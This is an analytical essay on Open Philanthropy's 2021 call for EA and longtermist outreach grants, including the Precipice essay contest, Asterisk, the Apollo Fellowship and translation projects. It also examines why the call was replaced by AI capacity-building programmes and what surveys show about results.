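Neha Singh ran a student essay contest on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential. Essays could be up to 1,200 words, and the top prize was $15,000. Singh's *Announcing a Student Essay Contest on The Precipice* invited students from any country, offered free copies to those who could not otherwise get the book, and asked readers to tell students unfamiliar with EA or longtermism about the contest. Singh also offered to send entrants information about other outreach programmes, so the contest could lead to more intensive involvement.

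The contest received between $334,000 and $389,000 in all, depending on which figures are right. Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest* page lists $195,470 for the first two grants, made in October 2021 to cover essay reviewers, books and prizes. An April 2024 copy from Open Philanthropy listed $240,000. Open Philanthropy did not explain the reduction, though Singh may have needed less than planned. For the January 2023 renewal, Open Philanthropy lists $73,000, while Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna make grants, lists $62,470. Good Ventures also lists a grant of $76,382 in March 2024.

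The contest received over 1,500 entries in 2022, according to Lumiere Education's *Winning the Eon Essay Contest*. This seems to be the only public count, and it comes from a company that sells research programmes to high-school students. About 1,000 of the entries answered the set questions, and many of the others were school assignments or essays written for different scholarships. Judges awarded up to ten points each for knowledge, style, originality and depth of analysis, and fewer than 100 essays scored at least 30 out of 40.

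If the first grants paid only for the 2022 round, each relevant entry cost about $200, and each high-scoring one about $2,000 or more. Two hundred dollars is a modest price for getting a student to read a whole book on existential risk and write about it. However, the off-topic essays suggest that many entrants mainly wanted the prize, the problem Bergal and Zabel had foreseen with large scholarships. Lumiere also recommended the contest as a way to impress university admissions officers. Neither Singh nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published what entrants did afterwards, so the cost per person who went on to work on these risks is unknown.

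The questions left room for disagreement. In 2023, Singh asked entrants aged 22 to 24 what was missing from the book, and told them that the omission could weaken one of its conclusions. This question gives students less reason to pretend to agree than a question about why existential risk matters, though the youngest entrants were not asked it.

The contest may have stopped. College Board's *Eon Essay Contest on The Precipice* lists a round from February to June 2025, open only to residents of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada outside Quebec. In January 2026 the listing still had no dates for a 2026 round, and in March Appily's *Eon Essay Contest* listed the contest as closed to applications. *USD25k for essays on global problems from high school*, which announces another contest that Open Philanthropy supported, thanks Singh for guidance.

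### Asterisk

*Asterisk* received the largest known grant from the call and has lasted longest. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $730,000 to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that hosted EA projects, to launch the magazine with Clara Collier as editor. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $937,231 in April 2023 and added $1,134,769 in May 2024, this time paying the magazine's own nonprofit, Obelus.

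The three grants total $2.8 million, more than half the amount the call awarded in its first year, but only the first was made through the call. By 2023 the foundation was deciding whether to keep funding a magazine it could already read, which is easier than deciding whether to back an untested one.

The editors launched *Asterisk* as a quarterly journal "from in and around Effective Altruism", for people who cared about improving the world but did not necessarily read EA forums. They now describe it as "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area" on its *About* page, which does not mention EA. Its subjects include whether AI will cause economic growth, Californian cults, and house-building in Africa. The editors publish four themed print issues a year and a blog, and the magazine is sold in bookshops and at newsstands across the United States. In late 2026 they were commissioning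 articles for a winter 2027 issue. The magazine's money comes from subscribers, donors and a grant from Coefficient Giving.

Dropping the label could help the magazine reach readers who would avoid an EA publication, which was the point of the call's media projects. It could also lead fewer readers to go on from an article to a career in the field. *Asterisk* does not give circulation figures on that page, and it would take a survey of its readers to tell which effect is larger.

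In 2025 the magazine also raised $70,000 through Manifund, a charitable funding site, for a fellowship for bloggers who write about AI. One supporter there was "impressed by how successful asterisk has been" and took this as evidence of Collier's skills. The comment suggests that the magazine has a good reputation among people who fund AI safety work, many of whom belonged to its original circle.

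### The Apollo Fellowship

Jason Xiao and Sam Huang ran the Apollo Fellowship, a camp for high-school and first-year college students who did competitive debate, one of the talents the call had singled out. The camp was the closest of the named projects to the summer programmes Bergal and Zabel had imagined. Participants were to learn about subjects including AI, existential risk, longtermism and utilitarianism.

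Open Philanthropy made four grants to the camp, totalling about $321,838. Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship*, an entry in an unofficial copy of the grants database, dates them to July 2022. There is no sign of a later grant, a published review or a camp in 2026, though a small summer programme could easily have continued unnoticed.

Even the number of participants does not seem to be public, so the cost per student is hard to judge. It would be about $10,700 if the grants paid for 30 students and about $3,200 if they paid for 100. The organisers may also have spread the money over more than one summer.

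This gap matters more than the missing circulation figures for *Asterisk* because Bergal and Zabel saw both great promise and a risk of harm to participants in camps for teenagers. The Apollo Fellowship could have supplied evidence on both, but its organisers do not seem to have published anything about how they protected participants under 18, what participants thought of the camp, or what participants did next.

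### Translations into Portuguese and Japanese

Ramiro Peres of EA Brazil gave the most candid account of a funded project. Peres applied in June 2022 and received the grant in August. The proposal, *Translating high-quality EA-content into Portuguese*, was to hire professional translators and have at least one EA member revise every text. The texts would support a free online course on EA at the Federal University of Uberlândia that October and would also be available to other Portuguese speakers.

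In *Translations in Brazil*, a review of the project, Peres answered the question of whether it had worked with "Well, sort of." The team published about 56,100 words, including a glossary of some 20,000 words, a list of organisations and answers to common questions about longtermism. The course began late, but its students were likely to use the material, so Peres counted the first aim as achieved. The texts attracted less attention online than Peres had hoped.

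Much of the work had little to do with translating. Until December 2022 the copyright status of many EA texts was unclear, and Peres had to ask authors for permission. One translator asked about an old article, and the organisation that had published it advised against translating it because its views had changed, even though the article was in the official *EA Handbook*. Peres also hired a consultant to improve the website's position in Google searches. Peres did not regret this, but found some of the recommendations laborious and expensive. Spending more on Google advertisements, which are cheap in developing countries, would have been easier, Peres thought. Peres concluded that, unless a translation supports a larger community project, buying advertisements probably brings more traffic than posting new texts.

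The review also weakens part of the argument for translating. Rose and Waldmann had argued that someone who reads a translated article is less likely to find similar ideas elsewhere, because so little exists in most languages, and so the translator can claim more credit for what that reader does later. Peres thought that, apart from some high-school students, most Brazilians likely to take an interest in EA could already read English well enough. For them, a translation competes for attention in the language they usually read, but does not give them access to ideas they couldn't already read about.

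Portuguese readers also had other translations. *Translations the Portuguese experience* describes seven years of translation by unpaid volunteers. One of them wrote in a comment that Open Philanthropy had approached the group about funding, and that its members had unanimously decided they did not need any. Some material would therefore have reached Portuguese readers without a grant, though Peres thought it would have been hard to supply the Uberlândia course without one. The funding probably made more difference to the course than to the website.

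Less is known about the Japanese project, on which Open Philanthropy worked with Luis Costigan of EA Japan. EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Japanese* lists several texts that the group posted between July 2023 and July 2024, including an essay by MacAskill defining EA and part of a career guide, but it doesn't connect them to this grant. The sizes of both grants are also unclear, because Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects* gives only a combined total for many languages, about $1,766,000 by April 2025.

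Part of that money came from the programme that Rose and Waldmann opened six days after Rose's update on the call for proposals. The programme made around 40 grants, worth about $950,000 in total, before November 2023. Waldmann then announced that the team no longer had the capacity to manage so many part-time translators and would instead look for people who could run larger translation projects full-time.

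Javier Prieto had suggested measuring what that programme achieved by delaying funding for a random selection of languages by a year or two, then comparing the results. Rose replied that the test was not worth the delay, and that with so few languages, other differences between the communities would obscure the effect. The second objection is strong for translations but weaker for an essay contest with 1,000 relevant entries. The organisers could have given a free book to a random half of the students who asked for one, then checked a few years later whether those students were more likely to be working on the risks Ord describes.

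## Why was the call replaced, and is there evidence that it worked?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the call or a reason for replacing it. When Rose and Bergal announced two new programmes in August 2024, they said only that the programmes had replaced the call. The team wrote more generally about its changing priorities and the results of its grants, starting with a review Zabel published during the call's first year.

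### Zabel's review of the team

In March 2022, Claire Zabel explained why her team was spending less time judging grants. Evaluating a grantee for the fifth time taught her much less than the first. The team's research suggested that its grantees were recruiting promising people at a reasonable rate, and the money available for longtermist work had grown. She therefore expected most grants the team wanted to make to be worthwhile, and thought closer scrutiny would rarely change a decision. She believed her staff's time was better spent creating open calls like the one for outreach projects.

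She had also begun to value the time of committed longtermists above money. Career advice from 80,000 Hours costs less per career change than a scholarship, but it takes many hours of skilled advisers' time, while a scholarship takes none. Zabel thought the short-term support her team offered through open calls tended to achieve less per dollar than many other kinds of outreach, but could achieve more per hour of work. Judged per hour of work, the call's value depends on how much staff time each good project took, which the team does not seem to have published.

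Alexander Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's wider strategy of longtermist open calls had found "hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects". The 25 grants Rose counted from the outreach call can only have been a small part of these.

Zabel admitted that she had hired too slowly, asked grantees for too much information for too long, and taken on too many projects at once. She had also not argued hard enough for promising grants with little evidence behind them, partly because she feared for her reputation if they went badly. When a reader asked what had gone well, she said she was mostly very satisfied with her past decisions. She said far more of her errors were grants with mediocre results than good grants she had missed. Among serious errors, she thought harmful grants and big missed opportunities were about equally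 common, though she had few examples of either.

She worried that the team would come to favour whatever was easy to measure, such as programmes with very many participants, popular media or work with famous people. On reflection, she leaned slightly towards helping exceptionally promising people in a more targeted way. This is in some tension with the call she had written eight months earlier, which favoured programmes that might reach tens of thousands of people a year.

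### Did the community grow?

Zabel had seen many new outreach projects start, and wanted to know whether growth in the EA and longtermist community would pick up again "in the next year or two". If it did not, she said, she would be "a lot more pessimistic" about the value of much of her team's work. Outsiders can partly check whether growth picked up.

The best figures for the period come from *Estimating EA growth rates* (2023), by Angelina Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Li combined data from 14 projects in and around EA and sorted them by how involved people were. She had data only up to August 2023, so the figures for that year are projections.

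| Stage of involvement | Examples | Growth in 2022 | Projected growth in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Newsletter subscriptions, website visits | 73% | 30% |
| Middle | Podcast listening, people starting to donate | 53% | 68% |
| Late | Conference attendance, career advice calls | 61% | 8% |

Growth was strong in 2022, as Zabel had hoped, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later described 2023 and 2024 as years of moderate decline in engagement with its programmes. In 2025, after Zabel's two years were over, engagement rose by 20 to 25% at every level. The number of people taking a first step, such as reading several pages of CEA's website, rose from about 47,000 to 58,000.

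Li's 2023 figures may also overstate growth. A commenter pointed out that many of them compare annual levels, which can rise while a community is shrinking. If a group grows steadily from 100 members to 200 in one year and then falls steadily to 180 in the next, its average size still rises 27%, from 150 to 190.

Much of what happened had little to do with outreach grants. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) found that most public measures of engagement with EA had a clear turning point after the collapse. The scandal also inflated some of the 2022 figures, because people looked up EA when it was in the news. Li found that the EA website's home page had 90,000 views that November and 37,000 the following February.

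Interest in AI risk, meanwhile, was growing. Li projected that Google searches for existential risk from artificial general intelligence would rise by 269% in 2023, while searches for effective altruism would fall by 21%. More people were still searching for effective altruism, but anyone who wanted to recruit for AI safety had less reason to go through EA first.

Zabel does not seem to have said publicly how she judged the outcome. The test was weak for her team and even weaker for the 2021 call, because the call's grants were too few and too recent to affect these numbers much.

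### From longtermism to catastrophic risks

The team gradually changed how it described its work. In July 2021, Bergal and Zabel hoped for a world in which EA and longtermism were "routine parts of conversation in intellectual spaces". They wanted to find young people who could "improve the long-term future". Open Philanthropy later changed that phrase on the page to "reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future". The age range and the model programmes stayed the same.

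In June 2023, Zabel came closest to giving a public rationale for such a change. *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world* (Zabel 2023) argues that people need not accept effective altruism or longtermism to work on preventing catastrophes. She presented this as her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position, and did not announce any change to the call.

At that time Zabel still led a team called Longtermist EA Community Growth, which Open Philanthropy later renamed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. According to its Open Philanthropy page, the team aimed to increase the number of people trying to prevent catastrophic events and to help them succeed, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. Zabel stepped down after more than five years in charge, and Open Philanthropy promoted Rose.

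Open Philanthropy as a whole was moving in the same direction. In *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* (2024), Berger wrote that a chaotic couple of years had led the foundation to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks.

In August 2024, Rose and Bergal's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited applications for projects on transformative AI, meaning AI that might change civilisation as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy's other new call was for programmes and events on a range of subjects.

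| | 2021 call | AI call | Programmes and events call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | EA, rationality, longtermism, global catastrophic risks | Risks from transformative AI | EA, global catastrophic risks, biosecurity, forecasting and others |
| Intended audience | People aged 15 to 25 for programmes, large audiences for media | Newcomers and people already in the field, from any profession | People at any career stage |
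| Kinds of project | Programmes for young people, media | Training, events, groups, media, career advice, shared offices, online forums | Programmes and events |
| Original target for an answer | Two months | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |

The AI call is narrower than the 2021 call in that it covers only one risk, but broader in that it is open to almost any project that helps people work on that risk or understand it. The 2021 call had proposed an undergraduate workshop and an online course on AI safety. For the AI call, Rose and Bergal suggested a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, a course for software engineers who want to move into information security, and a London group for mid-career professionals. They also wanted events to bring together people who disagree about AI. They did not set an age range, and neither of the new calls contains the word "longtermism".

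Media projects on subjects other than AI lost their dedicated call. Someone proposing another general magazine like *Asterisk* would probably have to use the team's general application form, which Rose and Bergal recommended for projects that no longer fitted. This may matter little, since they also told applicants that their choice between the new calls was unlikely to affect the outcome.

Both programmes were still open in 2026, with no closing date. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* and *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk* both give a target of three months for most decisions. The target in the first was previously eight weeks.

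The old call was most likely replaced because it no longer described what the team wanted. Rose had already expanded it in 2022 to include AI safety recruitment and mid-career professionals, and by 2024 AI was important enough to the team to have its own programme. This was a change of emphasis, though. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it said that its capacity-building programme had "always had a mix" of work on AI and work that cut across different risks. The 2021 terms had allowed for closing the call if it was not worth running or had funded enough, but Rose and Bergal gave neither reason. No published source seems to connect the decision to FTX or to the withdrawal of any other funder.

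### The 2023 survey

The main evidence about results comes from a second survey, similar to the one in 2020. Asya Bergal published some of its findings in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The team again asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for their top four influences, without giving them a list to choose from.

Of the 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA's main conferences (12%). Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was named by 11%.

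These are impressive figures for the team's grants as a whole, even with Bergal's caveats. Some respondents came from organisations that do this kind of work, and all knew that their answers were going to a funder of it. As in 2020, the survey also left out people who had tried a programme and lost interest.

The figures provide very little evidence about the 2021 call. The most popular answers were kinds of organisation and event that the team was already funding when the call opened. None of the five recipients Rose named is in the published table. One of the 20 or so other recipients might be, but nobody outside the foundation can tell without a list of them.

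Absence from the table isn't evidence of failure either. Bergal wrote that the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and the first grants to *Asterisk*, the Apollo Fellowship and the Brazilian translators all dated from 2022. A 17-year-old who entered the essay contest in 2022 would probably still have been at school or university when the team ran the survey. The table also has no entry with fewer than five mentions, so it might omit a project that three or four people credited.

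MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, shows how misleading an early count can be. Only six respondents named it in 2023. Three years later it was one of the team's biggest grantees, and Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that his AI safety organisation, Apollo Research, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

The survey offers somewhat better support for the kind of project the call was meant to produce. Seven respondents named ESPR, the summer camp Bergal and Zabel had used as a model. In 2020, Ryan Carey could not think of anyone in Britain or the EU who had gone from such a camp to full-time EA work. Seven is a small number, but camps are small too, and calculating a success rate would require knowing how many teenagers attended and what became of the rest.

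Bergal also published accounts by nine people whose work she thought valuable. In one, Aric Floyd, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, says he taught at the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers, and later at "the Apollo program in the UK". This is probably the Apollo Fellowship for young debaters, which the call funded, but the Open Philanthropy grant page gives no location, and the biography in METR's *Aric Floyd* mentions only Atlas.

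Even if the two are the same, Floyd was there as a teacher, so his account doesn't show what the camp did for its students. Working at these camps did help his career, because he got to know Chana Messinger, who later brought him into 80,000 Hours. But when Bergal asked what had mattered most, he talked about a 2022 workshop on AI risk and about established members of the community approaching him personally.

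### The multiplier argument

Bergal published these findings to persuade more people to do capacity building. Her argument starts with someone who can spend a little time either on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to spend the rest of their career on it. If the friend agrees, the recruiter almost doubles their own lifetime impact.

The argument depends on how valuable the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Suppose the recruiter spends one year of a 40-year career on recruiting instead of that work. If the recruit would be equally good at the work, recruiting is the better use of the year as long as it has more than about a 1 in 40 chance of adding someone who would never otherwise have joined.

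The odds needed are much higher if the friend would have joined anyway. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that meeting people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had perhaps sped things up by six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell thought he would probably have entered AI governance without the two programmes that helped him, though much more slowly. If a typical recruit starts six months earlier, a year of recruiting has to reach two such people to break even.

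Bergal considered the second premise well supported, because so many people in the surveys and testimonials credited deliberate efforts to recruit or help them. She had less evidence for the first. In 2022 Zabel had hoped for research comparing recruitment with direct work, but four years later Bergal wrote that she had no rigorous way to make that comparison. She thought that many of the people larger AI safety organisations were about to hire could found or help build a capacity-building organisation, and would achieve more by doing so.

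Some of the people she consulted agreed strongly. Hazell said that he would move "a decent number" of researchers and policy staff into this work if he could. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not know how many of those people had the necessary ability, but thought that any who did should strongly consider it. Bergal and Hazell both work for the funder, which is a reason to treat their enthusiasm with some caution. The foundation has nevertheless acted on it. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, up from $60 million in 2021.

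Her essay also compares the two kinds of project in the 2021 call. She thought most people who produce books, blogs or videos should expect a small audience, although the rare successes have been extremely influential. She considered programmes and events a better choice for most founders because they can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. She speculated that meeting others at the same stage makes a career change feel possible to people who had only thought about it in the abstract.

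If she is right, a funder should judge its media grants as a group, since one great success could make up for many failures, and should expect more consistent results from its camps and workshops. Her evidence is stronger for media grants, because a failed magazine is easy to see, while surveys of those who stayed miss the people whom a mediocre retreat put off.

### Objections to capacity building

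Bergal acknowledged that this work can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make things worse. She and Zabel had warned about the first two risks in 2021, and she now gave Bankman-Fried as an example of the third. Her best guess was that the good had substantially outweighed the bad, but she did not explain why in detail.

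Several readers worried that some recruits might end up making AI more powerful. One commenter replied that if, hypothetically, 10,000 people were advancing AI and 1,000 were working on safety, a programme that added 500 to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The same commenter cited a survey of MATS alumni in which 78% were doing alignment research, including those working independently, and 1.4% were working to advance AI. Someone from MATS gave a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to each one in a job advancing AI. Both figures are reassuring about where alumni go, but the hypothetical programme would still add 500 people to the work that the critics wanted to slow down.

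Another reader said that earlier efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader thought that these efforts had probably done far more harm than good if those companies were counted. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms so broadly should also count the benefits broadly, including a community with a long public record of taking the dangers seriously.

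Commenters also disagreed about whether newcomers could become useful soon enough. One expected AI systems to overtake top human experts by 2028, and guessed that half of the people entering AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI as researchers. Others replied that much of new people's value comes from policy and communication work, and that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved.

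Short timelines also weaken the multiplier argument. If only the next four years matter, someone who starts work after a year of recruiting has three left. For that year to be worthwhile, the chance of success has to be more than one in three, instead of one in 40. This is a bigger problem for programmes like those Bergal and Zabel proposed in 2021 than for most of what the team funds now. A 15-year-old who attended a camp in 2022 would be about 19 in 2026, although one commenter had seen high-school students become useful in under a year.

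Habryka himself objected that people lump very different kinds of work together. He believed that some capacity building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind achieves. When a reader asked how to tell them apart, he offered a rough test. He was wary of work that steers people into places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves, and he favoured work that puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

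The 2021 call has elements of both. A magazine that explains difficult subjects carefully would probably pass Habryka's test, but a program might fail it if it recruits gifted teenagers in the hope that some will reach senior posts in national security, one of the careers Bergal and Zabel had in mind.
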